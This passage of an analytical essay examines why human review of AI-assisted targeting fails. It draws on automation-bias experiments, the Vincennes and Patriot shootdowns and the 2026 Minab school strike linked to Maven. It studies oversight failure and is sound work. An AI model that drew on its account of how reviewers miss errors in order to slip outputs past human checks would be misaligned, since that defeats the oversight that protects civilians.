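If a system's errors are treated like the targets in the 2005 luggage experiment, we can roughly estimate how many a reviewer would overlook. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with the participants' 7% miss rate overlooks 35 of them. If only 10 are wrong and the miss rate is 30%, the reviewer overlooks 3. Each error is about four times as likely to be overlooked in the second case, but far fewer are overlooked in total.

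A smaller improvement in the software can increase the number of uncaught errors. In another invented example, a system makes 200 errors in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 40 get through. The developers reduce the errors to 50, but the reviewer gets bored and catches only 10%, so 45 get through. If the system made fewer than 40 errors, even a reviewer who caught none would let fewer through than before. Better software usually means fewer uncaught errors, but a reviewer who caught 80% of errors in a test of the old version may not catch 80% with the new one.

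The remaining errors also tend to be harder to see. Retraining soon removes obvious errors, such as a cloud labelled as a school bus. A plausible error, such as a correctly outlined building with an outdated description, can survive many rounds of correction because nobody reports it. Managers may also respond to good results by assigning fewer reviewers or allowing less time for each check.

### The 2026 argument about speed

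During the war against Iran, whether people have time to check targets became a political question. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

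An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, goes further, saying that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans will always decide what to shoot, while AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. These assurances don't fully answer the critics' worry that a person may formally decide without having had time to check.

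Whether 1,000 targets a day is too many depends on the number of reviewers. If each target needs an hour of one person's time, 125 people working eight hours a day could review them all. A cell of 20, the size used in the US exercises, would have less than ten minutes of one person's time per target for all its work. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, it would have 28 minutes. Armed forces can also check fixed targets such as airfields before a war starts, so the number of strikes in a day can differ from the number of reviews. However, the information may then be out of date by the time of the strike.

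Supporters of the technology reply that speed can give people more time for judgement. Kahn argues that, ideally, AI lets people hand over technical details and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as compliance with the laws of war. Some of the work that Maven replaced needed no judgement. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls in a video that KTVZ quotes that staff had to move detections by hand from one system to another.

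Whether analysts use the time software saves to check targets more carefully or to process more of them depends on what commanders ask for. Suppose 20 analysts have 160 working hours a day between them, and each target takes an hour of clerical work and 20 minutes of checking. They can process 120 targets a day. If software cuts the clerical work to five minutes and the number of targets stays the same, they can spend 75 minutes checking each one. If they still check each target for only 20 minutes, they can process 384. In testimony to a House committee, Stanley (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. That reduction doesn't show how long anyone spent looking for errors, and no figure for this appears to be public.

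How much time automation gives the operator also depends on which step it speeds up. If a sensor detects an approaching person two minutes earlier, the operator has two more minutes before that person reaches the fence. But the operator gains no time if the software recommends a response two minutes earlier and the commander expects an immediate answer.

In a 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The group accepts that speed has military value but argues that supervision by a human on the loop turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Five seconds could let an attentive operator stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a marked ambulance. But it is a quarter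 of the time in the 20-second example, and far too short to check whether the intelligence behind a target is still true.

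## Do operators trust the machine too much or too little?

Even with enough time, an operator may give the machine's output too much or too little weight. Automation bias means accepting a wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, despite available evidence that the machine was wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice, or trusting the machine less than an equally good human source.

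Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose the software at the invented perimeter labels a farmer "hostile" and the operator sends an armed patrol, although the video shows that the man is carrying a hoe. The operator makes an error of commission by acting on the wrong label. If a man climbs the fence in plain view of a camera on another night, and the operator does nothing because the software raised no alert, that is an error of omission. An operator who would send a patrol on a guard's word but ignores the same warning from equally reliable software shows algorithm aversion.

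Counting accepted and rejected alerts does not show whether operators trust the machine too much or too little. Most alerts at the perimeter are false, so a good operator rejects nearly all of them. Researchers also need to know which outputs were wrong and what evidence the operator had. The experiments differ on both points, and their results conflict.

### Advice that nobody could check

The most worrying results come from a task in which people could not recheck the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students played drone operators. They saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

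A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a wall, then gave its opinion. The student answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it did not analyse the pictures. It disagreed with the student in half of the 12 trials, whether or not the student was right.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. When the robot agreed, as it did in half the trials, they almost always kept their answer. If first answers were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or disagreed, overall accuracy fell from 72% to 63%. Students deferred to the projected robot as often as to the one in the room.

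In a second experiment, with 423 adults online, participants changed their identification more often, in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Accuracy can fall below chance because a robot that contradicts a right answer is always wrong. A person who was right 65% of the time and switched whenever the robot disagreed would score only 35% in those trials. Participants changed their answers almost as often when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box (65.1%) as when the humanoid spoke (67.9%), which matters because military software usually looks more like the text box.

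People who did not change their answers also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A commander who hears that a person and a machine both identified a target may similarly treat this as two independent confirmations.

Whether it makes sense to give way depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, the person is right with probability *a*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. Then

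chance that the machine is right when they disagree = *m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *m*)]

When a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with a machine, the machine is right in 28% of cases if it guesses at random, 50% if it is as accurate as the person, and 78% if it is 90% accurate. The person should therefore defer only to a machine that is more accurate than they are. Participants in the second experiment believed the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability 3.78 on average and their own 2.85 on a five-point scale.

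The students had little chance of discovering their mistake. Nobody told them which answers were right, and a student with 72% accuracy would agree with a perfect robot in about nine of 12 trials and with a random robot in six. Students unsure of their memory could easily blame themselves for the extra disagreements. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people believe an untested machine too readily, but weaker evidence that an operator would ignore a contradictory picture still on the screen. They also did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so a confident stranger might have had the same effect.

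### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task with more visible evidence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

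People changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice was random and contradicted the first answer about half the time, so people gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements, less often than in either drone experiment. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for an AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

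Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion to AI among beginners, over-reliance among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know most.

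Switching is an imperfect measure of judgement, though, because it includes changes from wrong to right. People at the top of the index might have been more discerning or just more stubborn. One result suggests they were more discerning. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But the evidence at the top of the index comes from few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

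In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because the harder rounds hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could verify the answer.

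| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half. The second pair is more useful for judging oversight because it estimates how often a wrong output changes a reviewer's answer, which was about one time in twelve for cadets. Even this rate includes some people whose first answer was already wrong, so the AI could not have turned them away from a right one.

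In most of the 229 cadet cases in the last row, the cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Correct advice came in about half of their 516 rounds, or roughly 258. If all 229 cases were refusals, cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which seems unlikely. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless treat the row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to follow correct advice.

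Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, they had about 60 chances to correct a mistake, and only about 30 of the 229 cases were real refusals. The civilian figure also mixes real refusals with other cases, but probably in different proportions, so the nearly identical percentages don't show whether cadets reject correct advice as often as civilians do.

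The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but military training may not be the cause. Civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. It also adjusts for background in AI and trust in AI, but neither predicted who followed wrong advice. If training did help the cadets, it helped in a way that these measures missed.

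The groups also took the test at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and because most people still know little about AI. But chatbots became widely available between the two tests, and people who have seen one produce a false claim may treat any AI's advice more carefully. A new civilian sample from 2025 would help separate the effect of that change from the effect of a military education.

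The cadets were also volunteers from a course whose director offered a little extra credit. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The researchers did not compare cadets before and after training, despite that article's headline. A stronger test would randomly assign some soldiers to a course on AI errors and give everyone the same task afterwards.

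Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Trusting the well-tested adviser more gained them nothing in the experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the adviser's credentials. It is a sensible habit elsewhere if the claims about testing are true, which the FTC disputed in the case of Evolv's scanners.

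### Strikes that people were slower to approve

The largest experiment with military personnel found that they trusted the machine too little. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system. The abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

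In the experiment mentioned earlier, participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human officers than from AI, but the difference disappeared with more detail. Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming that people will defer to AI in war. He also cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so participants were not responsible for real strikes.

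Approval rates can show whether people treat two sources differently, but not whether they trust either one too much. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer receives 100 targets from an AI and 100 from human officers, and 20 in each group are wrong. The reviewer approves 70 of the AI's targets and 80 of the officers'. The 70 could all be valid, or they could include all 20 wrong ones. In the second case, the reviewer is more skeptical of the AI than of the officers but has caught none of the AI's errors.

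The gap in approval between software and officers shows aversion to the software only if the two are equally reliable. If an army's software is less reliable than its officers, people should approve fewer of the software's targets. To detect over-trust, researchers have to include targets they know to be wrong, give participants enough evidence to discover the errors, and count how many of those targets participants approve. The published summaries of the Israeli study compare the two sources but don't report such a count.

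The finding about detail has the same problem. More information could close the gap in approval rates by leading people to approve more of the AI's valid targets, to approve more of its targets whether valid or not, or to be more critical of the officers. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be a benefit, but equal approval rates are not enough to show that this happened.

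The Israeli result seems to conflict with reports, which Fortune (2024) could not verify, that checks on Lavender's targets took only seconds. They could both be true, because an officer might distrust the software but approve its targets when superiors want the list processed quickly. Survey participants don't face that pressure. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures direct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and need not reflect any bias in the operator.

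Distrust of the machine can also kill people, as it did when the crew of the USS Vincennes disbelieved the ship's Aegis combat system. Distrust usually protects civilians when an AI recommends a strike, but it is dangerous when the machine correctly shows that an aircraft is harmless.

### Labels on a visible scene

In Australian simulations, people could compare the machine's output directly with what they saw. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers control a simulated gun with a mouse (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached or passed friendly soldiers. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

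Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. The person carried a rifle or a camera in the first set of clips and a gun or a phone in the second. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

Trainees ignored the wrong labels even though they made many mistakes when judging the scene themselves. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the sharper version of the first set of clips, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only 29% when the person held a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, who posed no threat. Correct labels should have helped most in these clips, yet the experiment detected no benefit.

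Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer what they see to what a machine tells them. The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect. In the sharper version of the second set, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a right decision with correct labels runs from about 28% below the average across the labelling conditions to more than three times that average, so the labels could have been useless or very useful.

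The labels described objects, as a surveillance-only system does. They did not identify anyone as hostile or recommend shooting. It is therefore unclear how the trainees would have responded to a judgment about intent, especially since earlier experiments found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information.

### Three months with an adviser

Most of these participants had worked with the machine for only a few minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre for three months. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both kinds helped with the same tasks, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

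At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer (49%), as did ten of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. About two-thirds of all cadets finished with their original answer.

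The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the person, since the percentages were nearly equal. But with so few cadets, the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered the questions again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked to reconsider. Every cadet also received the advice in the same order, and many may have welcomed the second recommendation because it was closer to their original view.

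The study cannot show whether cadets trusted the robot too much, because the dilemma had no correct answer. It does show that what people say about a machine can differ from how they use it. Several cadets wrote that they distrusted a computer's morals, but as a group, those advised by a robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by a human. An armed force that measures trust only with questionnaires could conclude that its operators are sceptical even though the software is changing their decisions.

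### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could people check the advice? | Known errors in the advice? | Human adviser for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone task with a robot | No, only from memory | Yes | No |
| Aircraft task, easier rounds | Yes, from what the picture had shown | Yes | Yes |
| Israeli strike approvals | Partly, and more so with added detail | None reported | Yes |
| Australian video clips | Yes, against the video | Yes | No |
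| Three months with an adviser | No correct answer existed | Not applicable | Yes |

People's access to evidence best explains how often they deferred to the machine. They deferred most often in the drone task, where they had only a fading memory to rely on, and the labels made no detectable difference when they could watch the scene themselves. The aircraft task fell in between. The same pattern appears within the experiments. In the first drone experiment, students who reversed their answers had reported an average confidence of 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 66 among those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed. In the aircraft task, people who got none of the practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice more often than those who got all of them right.

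This is roughly what the formula for disagreements recommends, but it has a serious weakness, because people have to guess how accurate the machine is. Without results from earlier decisions, they rely on how the machine is described, how it behaves or what they think of AI in general. Operators who review intent scores are in much the same position as the students with the robot, because nobody may ever learn whether a score was right. Those who review object labels can at least look at the object, which puts them closer to the Australian trainees.

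High stakes do not consistently make people sceptical of machines. In the Israeli study, the gap between human and machine was larger when a strike threatened more civilians. Yet the students in the drone task had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike, and most still deferred to the robot. One difference is that people approving targets can see refusing to strike as the safe choice. Holbrook and colleagues made refusal look less safe by telling participants that enemies left alive would also kill civilians.

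Even so, their participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". That fits the Israeli result, since in both cases people were more cautious about a machine's advice when following it would mean killing someone. It also suggests that in defensive work, a guard may be especially likely to accept a machine's mistake when it labels a real intruder harmless.

Training may explain part of the difference between cadets and civilians, but it does not explain all the results. Cadets resisted most of the wrong advice in the aircraft task, while almost half of the cadets in the three-month study followed their adviser on how many soldiers' lives should be risked to save civilians. Cadets may have been right to treat the two tasks differently, because they could check advice about an aircraft against a picture of its wing but had no comparable way to check advice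 about risking lives.

The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate because none of the experiments varied time while keeping the evidence the same. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave people less time and also obscured the aircraft more. In the drone task, the photographs passed quickly, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. An armed force would need to know the effect of time pressure before deciding how many targets a reviewer can handle.

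The frequency of errors also matters. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, far more often than an armed force would tolerate in most targeting software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The 8.3% rate for cadets might therefore be higher with a system that is right 99 times in a row before making a mistake. It might also be lower if operators learn over time which kinds of mistake the system makes.

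### When the machine says nothing

None of these experiments tested errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Kahn and colleagues could not observe such errors in the aircraft task because people could revise their first answer only in rounds where they received a recommendation. The drone task, the Israeli study and the three-month study also gave people something to accept or reject. The Australian clips included scenes without labels, but in every clip the trainee had to watch one person and decide whether to shoot.

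Whether the operator at the hypothetical perimeter notices an intruder that the detector has missed depends on whether they still watch the cameras when there is no alert. An experiment could measure this by showing two groups the same video of intruders and giving only one group an alert system, set to miss some of them. If the group with alerts overlooked more of those missed intruders than the group without, the difference would show how many more intruders people miss when they rely on the system to alert them.

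The evidence on experience has a similar gap. The participants were mostly students, cadets or members of the public, and even the Israeli personnel made simulated decisions. None of the studies followed operators through months of real shifts while recording the machine's output, the evidence on the screen, the operator's decision and what turned out to be true. Such a study could show whether trust gets closer to a system's real accuracy with use, or grows until the first serious mistake. It would also have to include the operator's colleagues and commander, because an operator with doubts may still approve a target that three other people have already accepted.

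## Four failures of oversight in the field

Investigations of real failures cover factors the experiments leave out, such as colleagues, impatient commanders, and records that someone else compiled years earlier. Four cases are documented well enough to compare what the system showed, how people responded, and which check failed. Two involve air defence, one an air strike, and one a school's security cameras.

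### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system.

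| Shortly before firing | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,000 to 8,000 feet, descending | About 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification reply | Mode II, a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use |

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

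The Mode II report probably arose because the ship's interrogator, which signals aircraft to send a coded reply, did not follow the airliner. An operator aimed it at the airliner near the airport and left it aimed there as the airliner flew on. It then seems to have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. After word spread through the control room that the contact was an F-14, crew members interpreted later data to fit that belief. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

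Aegis measured the aircraft's movements and displayed its reply code, but it did not classify the aircraft as civilian. A Mode III code is consistent with an airliner but does not prove that an aircraft is one, and the ship tracked the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy". The inquiry does not support the common account that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. Kahn and colleagues describe the case as a rejection of correct machine output, but this is true only of the measurements. Even there, "rejection" is imprecise, because the sailors who announced a descent apparently believed they were reading it from their screens.

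Nobody has fully explained the altitude error. One theory, which Fisher and Kingma discuss in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (2001), is that a reused track number caused it. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 when the ships' systems merged their tracks. The system later reused 4474 for a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's correct altitude instead of the airliner's.

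An officer in the control room called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but did not find it, probably because it had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft was not a threat. The Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings, many of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and its captain took the silence as further evidence of hostility.

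The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing a gun battle, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before. To check the altitude himself, he would have had to read the numbers on a console instead of relying on his crew's summary. The check failed among the several people who relayed information from the console to him, all of whom had heard that the aircraft was an F-14.

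### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the software classified them as missiles.

In the first failure, an air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, killing both airmen. The aircraft's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent an identification query, got no reply, and fired, believing they were defending themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide.

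The board listed several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery lacked some identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could not easily compare its picture with other units'. The battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed if the crew had waited.

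It is debatable whether this was automation bias, which requires available evidence that the machine was wrong. The crew could approve the shot but had very little with which to judge it. They had a plausible label, no identification reply and no second sensor. Observing a few more seconds of flight would have given them their best evidence, but waiting would have been dangerous if the label was right.

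On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command later found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Commanders had tightened control over firing before the shootdown. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the order allowed the system to fire. If that account is right, the people who gave the order did not know that it removed the last human decision before firing.

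The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It criticised an operating philosophy designed for heavy missile attacks, in which the system worked largely automatically and crews learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

The board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. The allies flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of about 4,500 to 1. Many of those flights never came near a battery, but others passed several, and the board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two wrong classifications. A crew that had seen the system work in every exercise, and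 so had good reason to trust it, could still face one of those errors.

### Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a walled compound in Minab, in southeastern Iran, that contained a Revolutionary Guard base and the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some parents were still on their way when the school collapsed.

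Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission concluded that a US strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. The Associated Press reports the Iranian state media figure as 168 in total, while Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports it as 168 children and 14 adults. Cohen's version is hard to reconcile with Airwars' list of names, which includes 34 adults.

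The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets.

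That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, writes that the database's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that GAO had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine (2026)).

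Those reviews may have made the target look better supported than it was. If every reviewer relied on the same entry, they only repeated one old piece of information. A review adds evidence only if the reviewer looks at something new, such as a recent image.

Other checks could still have stopped the strike. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained warnings that intelligence about some sites was badly out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, bypassed these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. Human reviewers would also normally look over a planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old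 and new images, but a reviewer who sees only a recent image of a walled compound has little reason to ask.

Target vetting, the check on whether intelligence is accurate and current, is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

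Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site either, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by EconoTimes. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon office for preventing such deaths. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said the lists were already well known to be out of date. The error was years old and predated the cuts, but the cuts removed some of the people who might have found it.

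In Minab, the lack of time was largely the military's own choice, because the building was not moving and the United States helped choose the day the war began. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, could not delay the aircraft approaching them. Commanders may have had good military reasons for the date, such as surprise, but they could still have left an unchecked building off the first day's target list, and they have a legal duty to verify what they attack.

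US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Fully reviewing each target would have taken a great deal of work, but a quick search might have been enough here. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Assuming, for illustration, that looking up a site on public maps and listings took two minutes, one person could check 1,000 sites in about 33 hours, or just over four working days. Such a search would miss secret or recently converted buildings, but this one had been a school for about ten years.

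### People, databases or software

Accounts conflict on what part the software played in the strike. In March, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts and outdated data. They argued that people had chosen the compound, a fixed target, in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. That month, officials also told The New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology".

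Later reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry described a larger role for software. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the first day's targets. People involved in the review said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

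According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, that confidence meant some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts are largely compatible. Analysts could have put the building on the list long before Maven existed, and Maven could then have carried the wrong label into its ranked recommendations. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in similar terms, in which the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". That phrase could describe a list made by software that sorted an existing database as well as one made by software that discovered the target.

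They differ on whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The wrong entry would still have been in the database, and hurried commanders might still have approved it. But staff who spent hours assembling a list by hand would have had more opportunities to notice a problem and no reason to think software had already checked for one. The later sources were closer to the inquiry, so their account of how staff behaved deserves more weight than the early denials. But they all spoke anonymously, and people who misjudged a target have some reason to blame the software.

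The reports also do not explain why some staff relied on Maven for warnings about old intelligence if the target-development platform already displayed them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over to Maven, which would be a fault in the software, or the people who saw them were not the people who used Maven's list, which would be a fault in how the command divided its work. If the warnings did not carry over, a person using Maven could easily have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the data were current. That would be an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the experiments did not test.

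Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. That is plausible for a system set up to do so. The system in use on 28 February apparently did neither to check the entry, so the argument supports building a better check but does not justify how the military used the software it had.

In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision to strike, and nobody has reported otherwise. But that person had a record that listed the building as a military site and a recommendation based on that record. Without a separate source, they could confirm only that the recommendation matched the record.

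### The unpublished inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon announced an independent investigation in March, and the investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. Cohen reported in July that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. An official replied that the delay came from a need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

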